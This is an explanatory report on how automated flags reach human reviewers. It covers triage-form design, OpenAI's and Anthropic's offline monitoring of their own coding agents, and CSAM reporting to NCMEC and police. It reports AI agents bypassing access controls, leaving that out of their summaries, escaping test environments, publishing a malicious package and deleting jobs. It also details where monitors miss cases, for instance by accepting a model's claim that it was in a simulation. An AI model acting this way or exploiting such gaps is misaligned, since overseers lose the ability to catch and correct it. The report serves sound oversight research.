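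Asking a model to reason before it gives a simple label does not always improve accuracy. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it gave the label before its explanation, and the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. Requiring the models to support their labels with evidence had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 3 to 8 points on two of the five datasets, though it made little difference on the others. This modestly supports including evidence links in a handoff, even if reviewers never open them.

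Most of these tests used puzzles and exam questions rather than triage. Choosing between "access controls" and "faulty code" resembles the classification tasks, where formats did little harm. Deciding whether an instruction at step 40 permitted an action at step 287 is closer to the reasoning tasks. The risk is greatest for the small models that often serve as first filters. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". Such a record goes straight into the queue because it has no formatting errors to attract attention.

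The software can present the model's output in a different order than the model wrote it. For example, it can let the model reason first, store or discard that reasoning, and then show the reviewer the evidence above the label.

### Designing the form

Definitions matter most at the edge of a category. A useful definition of "circumvention of access controls" might include an agent that takes another team's token after a refusal and exclude one that uses a token its user pasted into the chat. It could also give a borderline example, such as a case where the user wrote "use whatever access you need", and state that such a case keeps the label but goes to a person. There is some evidence that definitions help, since people who consulted the official CVSS documents while scoring gave more accurate answers.

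A model may ignore the definitions and guess from the label names. A triage team could check for this by copying a test design from *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026), which replaces the names with invented words such as "tomil" and "varek". With four equally common categories and no definitions, a model should be right about 25% of the time. If accuracy stays near that level after the definitions are added, the model isn't using them.

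The order in which the instructions list the severity levels might also influence the rating. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) examines a remedy where the model rates each case twice, with the levels listed in opposite orders, and software rounds the average, so a 3 and a 4 become a 4. For severity, it may be better to tell the reviewer that the two ratings differed, because rounding hides the difference.

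An "other" option has a mathematical argument behind it. When a program blocks every label outside the list, it divides the probability of each remaining label by Z, the total probability of the labels it allows:

new probability = old probability / Z.

Suppose a model gives 40% to "circumvention", 20% to "faulty code" and 40% to a kind of harm that isn't on the list. Restricting the model to the list divides each listed category's probability by their total, Z, which is 0.6, so "circumvention" rises to 67%. That helps if "circumvention" is right. If the unlisted harm is right, its probability falls from 40% to zero, and the wrong label has a token probability of 67%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking invalid answers can't reduce accuracy if the reasoning stays the same and the true answer is on the list. Including an "other" option ensures that the list always covers the true answer.

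A model may still not use the option. MedGemma, for example, never answered "uncertain". More specific choices might help, such as the separate marks for inconclusive evidence and unclear policy that Bachar and colleagues gave their models. Someone should also regularly read the cases marked "other" and create a new category when similar ones accumulate. This advice and any limit on the number of "other" cases come from practical experience.

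Some cases need several labels. The coding agent got round an access control and then left this out of its closing message, which could count as misleading the user. If the form allows only one label, one of these two problems will be undercounted. But if it allows several, ten categories give 1,023 possible combinations, so two models' labels may match on the main problem but differ on the others. A sensible compromise is one main label for routing and optional extra labels for counting, although this too is based on practice rather than experiments.

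Each record should include the versions of the category scheme and the instructions, as well as those of the severity scale and the model. This takes almost no effort and doesn't need a trial to justify it.

If a handoff must include a reason for escalation, the software should supply it where possible. If a rule sent the case because confidence fell below 90%, the program can record that reason exactly, and the model doesn't need to explain it. The model can add a sentence about why its confidence was low, though Bachar and colleagues did not test whether such reasons help reviewers. The software should not reveal that a case is only a random check until the reviewer has finished, because she may read it less carefully if she knows.

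The same division of labour suits the "not checked" field. The program that sends the log to the model selects which steps to include, so it can write "steps 1 to 282 not read" without any risk of invention. A model asked to list its own gaps might invent a plausible answer to fill the field. An FAA procedure for air traffic controllers offers a precedent for recording status early. It tells them to note each relevant item as soon as they can, so that nobody forgets it or gets it wrong. But the value of a "not checked" field in machine triage is untested.

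The reviewer also needs a way to correct the label. In I-PASS, the receiver repeats the message back to catch misunderstandings, but automated systems rarely allow this. Corrections can partly replace that step if the form keeps both the system's label and the reviewer's, and if agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. Corrections are the team's best material for revising the label definitions, but they improve later decisions only if someone reads them.

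## How do AI companies pass findings about their own agents to human reviewers?

The companies that build coding agents also use them, and the agents produce far more logs than staff could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" for the transfer of work from people to AI rather than the passing of a case to a reviewer.

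OpenAI and Anthropic use other models to read full transcripts of their own agents' sessions and flag suspicious behaviour for staff. This is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted, too late to stop the action. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known to have published information about their offline monitoring.

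### OpenAI's alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, read whole sessions, including the users' messages and the agents' actions and written reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. It gave suspicious sessions a severity level, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within about 30 minutes.

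IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the system read tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed. No real session reached the top level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly and consistently pursues its own goals.

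A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so people could open every one. Many came from staff deliberately trying to provoke the agents, so alerts from ordinary work were even rarer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions reached a person. That small a share would be fine if the other sessions were harmless, but we can't determine that from the figure.

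OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every session employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. An engineer will probably report an agent that deletes her files, but she may never notice one that weakens a safety test.

A monitor and an agent from the same company may also share blind spots. OpenAI has several models, including older ones, read each session, which should help if the older models make different mistakes.

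### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a longer chain. For more than 90% of employees, a supervisor model checked at least 10% of the edits and commands that Claude Code produced. Each check also covered the agent's earlier actions in the session, so the supervisor saw more than 10% of all actions. In the invented case, the agent took the token and then ran 125 more steps. If each of those steps had an independent 10% chance of being checked, the supervisor would almost certainly have seen the agent take the token.

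The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a tool similar to the one Anthropic uses to monitor computer use summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Anthropic had expanded the system by its next risk report, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, two newer models now read samples of internal traffic. One sees only what the agent wrote, while the other also sees the prompt. The samples range from every response in some common coding tools to 0.02% of the least closely watched traffic. In the invented case, the engineer's permission came in her message at step 40, which was part of the prompt, so the first model could have known about it only if the agent had mentioned it.

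| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a week | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Transcripts that people review each week | About 20 | About 50 |
| Transcripts reviewed per flag | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the monitors and the traffic they cover have changed. But flags grew tenfold while the amount people read grew only two and a half times, so the result now depends even more on the software that chooses the 50 for human review.

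Pistillo and colleagues express the same gap as a share of all activity. The August monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review 50 of these, or 0.0001% at most. Serious cases are so rare that having people read more transcripts at random would hardly help. It matters much more whether the 50 they review include the worst cases of the week.

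Anthropic could in principle drop the filter and have people review every flag. At three minutes each, 100,000 flags a week would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for 125 people. Long transcripts would probably take more than three minutes. A filter is therefore reasonable, provided the company knows what the filter discards.

Spot checks of discarded flags are a weak test of whether a triage system is discarding serious cases. If reviewers opened 300 at random and found nothing serious, about 1% of all discarded flags could still be serious. With 100,000 discarded flags a week, that would be up to 1,000 serious cases. It is more practical to send known bad cases through the system and count how many reach reviewers.

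### Losing half the test cases

Both companies already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. In February, Anthropic reported that its supervisor flagged 91% of 187 subtle attacks, 98% of 46 attacks from another set and all 37 from a simple set. It also caught all five attacks that staff had made by editing real sessions. But these tests did not include the second model, which discards flags.

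GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge a monitoring system from figures like these, because later filters may remove an attack that the monitor caught. Suppose a company's monitor flags 90% of 1,000 test attacks, its filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of the ones they receive:

| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the attack | 90% | 900 |
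| Filter keeps the flag | 70% | 630 |
| Reviewer escalates the case | 80% | 504 |

The company could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%, even though reviewers raised the alarm for only about half of the attacks. The filter drops 270 attacks, more than the monitor and the reviewers miss combined. A perfect monitor would raise the share of attacks that end in an alarm to only 56%, while a filter that kept 95% of flagged attacks would raise it to 68%. If the monitor covered only half of all sessions and attacks were spread evenly across sessions, the original 50% would fall to 25%.

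Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each stage's rate is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks are blatant and every stage catches them. For the 50 subtle ones, the monitor flags 80%, the filter keeps 40% and reviewers escalate 60%. If the company tests each stage separately on all 100 attacks, the rates are again 90%, 70% and 80%, which multiply to 50%. But when the attacks go through the whole chain, reviewers escalate about 60 of them, because the same 50 blatant attacks pass every stage. They escalate only 19% of the subtle attacks, which people are least likely to notice by other means. A useful test therefore sends the same attacks through the whole chain and reports the results for subtle ones separately.

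GovAI makes five recommendations, and the companies have published some of what it asks for:

| GovAI's recommendation | What OpenAI and Anthropic have published |
|---|---|
| Report the share of output that monitors read in each type of deployment | OpenAI: 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Anthropic: sampling rates for different types of traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic: only the share that the monitor flags, before later filters |
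| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Neither company has published a figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic: usual time to human review. OpenAI: timings for a real incident |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Anthropic: a test with five edited real sessions, besides artificial ones |

The other recommendations are less useful without the last one, because a company could score well on every measure by testing with crude attacks. High scores would then be weak evidence that it could catch a capable agent. Realistic attacks are harder to produce because there are few real ones to copy. Editing real sessions is a good start, but five edited sessions are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably. A monitor that catches only 60% of such attacks would still catch all five about 8% of the time.

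### Testing the people

The human reviewer is the least tested part of the chain. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They add that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag faults in training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Some environments let a model score well by cheating, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, these faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

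These reviewers judged training tasks rather than the behaviour of agents at work, and Anthropic doesn't say how often they were wrong. But faults were common in this material, and the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during a month-long freeze in April. The reviewers therefore had more reason to take a flag seriously than people who see mostly false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

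Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor for attackers, throughout the agents' activity. The company would then count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US law already requires similar tests of airport security staff, who see fake images of weapons among real X-rays, and of medical laboratories, which receive samples whose contents only the sender knows.

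A company with a chain like the one in the 1,000-attack example could do this with little extra work for its reviewers. If it planted eight attacks a week, about five would reach the reviewers, a tenth of what Anthropic's reviewers read each week. After a year, it would have about 400 results for the whole chain and 260 for the reviewers alone, enough to estimate each rate to within about five percentage points. Estimating the rate for one particular kind of attack would take longer.

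Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well a company detects real problems, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research also tests monitors for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may benefit from more testing. The case for testing doesn't depend on Apollo, though, because the monitor's score doesn't show how often a tired researcher closes a case that should have stayed open.

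*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that a member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

### From flag to action

A correct flag can still arrive too late, or the reviewer can take hours to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one incident they describe, an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

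The monitoring and the handoff took at most 18 minutes of the total, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. OpenAI would have gained more by shortening the time after the handoff, for example by letting the first reviewer pause a run before the investigation is complete. OpenAI expects its reviewers either to identify a false positive quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often they do.

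Anthropic's offline reviews are slower. People almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. These reviews can help Anthropic learn from mistakes and improve the next model, but they happen far too late to stop an agent while it is deleting files.

For urgent cases, the company needs a control that acts before a person does. In August, Anthropic introduced one for its tests of unreleased models. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent has therefore stopped by the time the reviewer examines the case. A false alarm interrupts the task, which is easy to accept in an evaluation but would be more annoying for an engineer in the middle of work.

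A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 transcripts a week, the backlog would take years to clear (100 weeks at that rate). But Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, and the 50 transcripts are those that remain after filtering, so another 5,000 flags would create such a backlog only if most of them passed the filter. The company could also move more staff to reviewing in an emergency, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that review could speed up. The number of cases that have passed every filter and are still waiting for a person would be a better warning sign than the number of flags.

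### Flags that nobody received

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. Classifiers normally block and flag conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the flagging on the contractors' platforms, so the classifiers sent reviewers no flags from there.

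The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of the exchanges were presumably harmless, and nobody knows how many flags the classifiers would have recorded.

After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the messages people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers so that the company can prevent them. Staff read all the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

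This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the rest. If none of the 30 sampled red-teaming transcripts was harmful, the true share of harmful transcripts could still be almost 10%, or about 36 of the 378. The search also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous messages, so any it missed never reached a reader. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

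For eleven months, no flags arrived from the contractors' platforms, which could have been mistaken for good news. A simple precaution would be to send a daily test message through each channel, using harmless text that should always produce a flag, and to alert someone if the flag doesn't arrive. This would have revealed the fault within a day. The test would confirm that the channel works, though it would not measure how well the classifier handles difficult cases.

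*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an incident involving an unmonitored agent. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and one of the helper agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of this from the damage. Anthropic believes the helper agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

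### A search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought the model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

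Staff found that set of transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The handoff failed before the transcripts reached a reviewer, because they never entered the part of the search that would have flagged them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. The first stage kept the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

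Finding all four is a useful but weak check. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they are an easier test than unknown ones. Planting a few dozen constructed incidents among the 481 million would have given a better estimate of what the search missed and tested both stages together.

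The wide first stage was still a sensible choice. A crude rule can check hundreds of millions of transcripts with little compute, and sending 9.2 million to Claude allowed for many false alarms. Internet access also leaves fairly clear traces. A search for agents that had subtly biased their research would have no equivalent first step, so it might have to use a capable model from the start.

People who had the transcripts still misjudged them at first. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's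 beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

A newer offline monitor made a similar mistake. When Anthropic tested it on the three incidents disclosed in July, it caught two but missed the most serious because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is working to make its monitors more robust to such claims. In the meantime, a handoff record can separate events from the agent's explanations. For the missed incident, the record would list "published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed" as an event and "believed it was in a simulation" as the agent's account.

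## What happens when automated flags reach, or fail to reach, the police?

Anthropic's reviewers can open the full transcript behind a flag, rerun the model and ask colleagues what happened. A police officer who receives a flag from a technology company has only what the company chose to send, and may need a search warrant to look at some of it.

US technology companies report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Federal law requires US platforms to report CSAM when they become aware of it. Since 2024, they must also report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. But as NCMEC's *Briefly* explains, the law doesn't require a report to contain any specific information about the offence.

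### From a match to a police officer

Many reports start with a hash, a short digital fingerprint of an image or video. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were using the list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes. A company's software compares the files on its service with the list and flags any match.

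At some companies a person then checks the flag. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* describes how Coop, a moderation tool, sends suspected CSAM to a separate queue that only certain staff can open, and guides the reviewer through the report. Other companies let software submit the report without anyone viewing the file, because they have too few reviewers or want to avoid exposing them to the material.

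NCMEC tries to work out where the people involved are and whether a child is in immediate danger. In the US it sends most reports to one of several dozen Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces. A task force can close a report, investigate it or pass it to local police.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day. Just over 300 companies sent nearly all of them, and five companies sent more than 75%. NCMEC escalated about one report in 400 as urgent.

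Much of what an officer can do with a report depends on a few parts of the form:

| Part of the form | Purpose | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| "File Viewed by Company" checkbox | Shows that an employee looked at the file | Companies often leave it blank |
| "Potential Meme" checkbox | Marks illegal images that people share as a joke or in outrage | Many memes arrive without it |
| "Generative AI" checkbox | Marks files that the company believes are AI-generated | Companies use it for several other things |
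| Free-text box | Lets the company explain anything else | Automated reports may leave it empty |
| Field for the hash match | None existed in January 2026 | Police can't see which known image the file matched |
| Field for chat transcripts | None existed in 2024 | Companies attach chats as files, which software can't easily translate |

### Eight reports before lunch

Researchers at Stanford interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups, and concluded that officers struggle both to keep up with reports and to tell them apart. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* gives the example of two reports that each describe someone who uploaded one image. One leads nowhere, while the other could lead police to a child the uploader is still abusing, and nothing in either report shows which is which.

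In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) use the interviews to imagine a detective's morning with eight new reports. Two are the look-alikes. The third contains a horrific new video, and she spends 30 minutes on it before realising that "bobthecat4" is the same person as "bobthecat3", whose case she has already passed on. Three more contain the same familiar meme and take 15 minutes to close. The seventh has a file she can't open without a warrant, and when she gets one, she finds the meme again. Only the eighth, a chat in which someone is blackmailing a child, gives her something clear to do.

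The morning is invented, and interviews can't measure how many children the police fail to reach because of poor reports. The researchers recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with outside researchers to link reports to arrests and identified victims. Without that link, a platform can't count how many of its reports helped.

### Who has looked at the file

Under the US Constitution, police generally need a warrant to search private files, but they can examine without one what a private person has already viewed and handed over. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this exception covers a reported file only if someone at the platform viewed it first. Other courts have held that a hash match to known CSAM is enough for police to open the file without a warrant. When Grossman and colleagues wrote in April 2024, the Supreme Court had not settled the question, and a cautious officer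 in a district with no ruling would get a warrant.

NCMEC can't open the file for the officer, because another appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. So what NCMEC and the police may do depends on whether an employee at the platform viewed the file. If an employee did view it but the company didn't tick the "File Viewed by Company" box, the officer has to treat the file as unopened.

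The 2016 ruling also makes it harder to improve the reports. Platforms search for CSAM voluntarily, and if NCMEC or the police told them what to look for, a court might treat the search as the government's own and exclude the evidence. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, NCMEC is therefore reluctant to put best practices in writing, and new staff at platforms learn from more established companies. NCMEC's policy website does list what makes a report useful, such as the user's name and email address, IP addresses with times, the files themselves and enough of the chat to show what happened. The Stanford researchers wanted a different organisation to publish a guide to the form's most important fields.

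### "Informational"

NCMEC labels each report a "referral" or "informational." A referral has enough information for police to consider investigating. An informational report has too little, or contains a widely shared image that the sender apparently sent without malice. Some police agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports, so giving a report that label closes the case there.

NCMEC marked about 37% of reports as informational in 2021, 51% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. The share fell to 22% in 2024, mostly because NCMEC and Meta had started to bundle certain informational reports together. Without the bundling, it would have been about 46%. For 2025, NCMEC gives more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so the categories must overlap and the figures don't give a comparable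 share for 2025.

A narrower measure, the share of company reports with too little information to tell where the offence occurred, rose from more than 8% in 2024 to more than 10% in 2025. But Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports in 2025, about 5% of the industry's total, and they contained almost no information. If none of them showed where the offence occurred, the other companies' share was probably nearer 5%, so their reports may have improved.

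### The box marked "Generative AI"

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The newspaper described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and other journalists repeated this for months. The press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was multiplying. NCMEC's blog post that autumn was more carefully worded but didn't explain what the total included.

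Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, had learned from interviews that companies tick the "Generative AI" box for different reasons. They may have found AI-generated images, a text prompt asking for them, a user's attempt to upload a real image into a prompt, or known CSAM in a model's training data. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that all of Amazon's reports were of the last kind. Amazon had scanned its training data for matches to known images, and said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

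Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that the checkbox was ambiguous. Amazon could have cleared up the confusion with a few sentences about where the files came from. Pfefferkorn also asks whether NCMEC ever pressed Amazon for an explanation when daily reports from Amazon's AI division rose from 84 to more than 2,000.

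NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system, but said no form can help if a company chooses not to give details. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026).

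In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defended its "deliberately cautious approach" and said scans of training data can't provide the same detail as tools on consumer services. This is partly fair, because an image collected from the public web has no customer account attached. But it does have a web address. Amazon later gave NCMEC the addresses of the confirmed images, and could presumably have sent at least some of them from the start.

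The January explanation was also wrong about what the files were. Amazon had told Bloomberg that it used an over-inclusive threshold that produced many false positives. NCMEC says it learned this only that week. After staff reviewed the matches, Amazon put the number of reports from training data in 2025 at 1,098,047. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. If the false-positive rate was the same throughout the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports in the widely reported total concerned abuse material.

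Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so its software wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800. When nearly all the items are harmless, even that rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Amazon needed to have people review the flags before it sent the reports, but it did so only afterwards. NCMEC couldn't have reviewed them instead, because the reports contained no files.

The false positives also matter to the dispute about warrants. Some hashing methods give similar images similar fingerprints, so that software can recognise a cropped or resized copy, and the company decides how similar the fingerprints must be to count as a match. A strict match to a known image is strong evidence, but 249 of every 250 of Amazon's matches were wrong. A court that accepts "a hash match" in place of a person viewing the image would need to know which kind of match it was, so a new field on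 the form should record the method and threshold as well as the match.

### Counting what the box covered

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the 1.5 million reports from 2025 that had some connection to generative AI:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with nothing police could act on | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | More than 12,000 |
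| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but no indication how | More than 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn had welcomed the January news as a sign that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very rare. The table is less reassuring, because about 182,000 reports involved people possessing, making or trying to make it. Even excluding Amazon's, about 40% of the reports were too vague to sort.

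Companies also leave the box empty when they should tick it. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. Amazon's reports contained no files, which presumably explains why they didn't add to the companies' figure. Counts based on the checkbox were far too high for reports and far too low for files. An officer can't rely on the box, whether ticked or empty, to tell whether the child in a picture is real.

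It would help to assess an image's content and its origin separately. A classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 gives reviewers a score for the risk that an image is CSAM and a separate signal for whether AI may have made it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In OpenAI's early tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Only the company knows whether an image came from a user or from a training set, so police can't learn this from the classifier.

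### Meta's tips

A company can also lose credibility with the police by sending too many reports or reports with poor content. In February 2026 McNulty testified in New Mexico's child safety trial against Meta. Hughes (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* that McNulty had written to the company in 2023 about its tips. Meta kept reporting the same viral images and memes. When a hacker had taken over an account, the report named only the original owner, which led police to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the task forces had stopped accepting Meta's tips because of their poor quality.

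New Mexico officials described many of the tips as "trash". According to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026), Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the excess. The law requires Meta to report a meme that meets the definition of CSAM, but that doesn't explain why so many memes arrived without a tick in the box that lets police set them aside. Small changes to an image can make a meme hard for software to recognise, which may account for some of these.

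McNulty also said that reports had improved over the last two years or so. New Mexico won a judgment that its Department of Justice values at $942 million, but the state's claims concerned Meta's product design and public statements, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the tips. NCMEC is also not a detached critic, since Meta and Amazon both support it financially and Amazon has a seat on its board.

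A task force that refuses a company's tips loses the good ones along with the bad. Refusing them saves officers' time and may well be the best choice for an overloaded unit, but a child in one of the good reports is then no better off than if Meta had found nothing.

### A flag in June, an attack in February

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people at home and at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". Some of her posts described scenarios of gun violence. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that employees raised the alarm and the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so, and banned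 the account.

The flag and the referral threshold measured different things. "Furtherance of violent activities" is a category of misuse that describes what someone is doing with ChatGPT. To refer a case to the police, OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which meant predicting what the person would do and how soon. A flag can correctly identify misuse without establishing that risk. The ban dealt with the misuse, and after that no further decision was pending.

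The attack came about eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. If so, the test was at fault, because requiring a risk to be both credible and imminent excludes anyone whose plans develop slowly, however worrying their conversations are. British Columbia and OpenAI disagree about whether the risk was credible. The province alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers thought it was and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. OpenAI has said it found no credible or imminent planning. The conversations haven't been published, so the public can't judge which account is right.

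OpenAI's reviewers also lacked some of the evidence. The attacker had a history of mental health contacts with the police, and had written elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. OpenAI presumably did not have the police records, and the police did not know about the chats. A company that applies a threshold to its own evidence will miss cases that look serious only when someone combines that evidence with police records. This is the best argument for referring some cases that seem doubtful on the company's evidence alone.

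A referral might not have prevented the attack, because officers could have visited her, found no grounds to act and left. The lawsuit's allegation that "one telephone call" could have prevented the tragedy has not yet been tested in court.

OpenAI's channel to the police was poor. The company happened to have meetings with provincial officials on the day of the attack and the day after, and mentioned no concerns at either. It did not ask the premier's office how to contact the RCMP until 12 February, according to Castanet's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge*. The ban had not worked well either, since the attacker had kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

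Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the failure "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the account and people had chosen not to escalate it. That is accurate but incomplete. The reviewers were applying a written threshold, and others using the same rule might have made the same decision.

### What OpenAI changed

Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reports that, after meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact with the RCMP and a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users. The government also asked OpenAI to review cases it had flagged earlier. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police.

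OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the current process. Classifiers and other tools flag an account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

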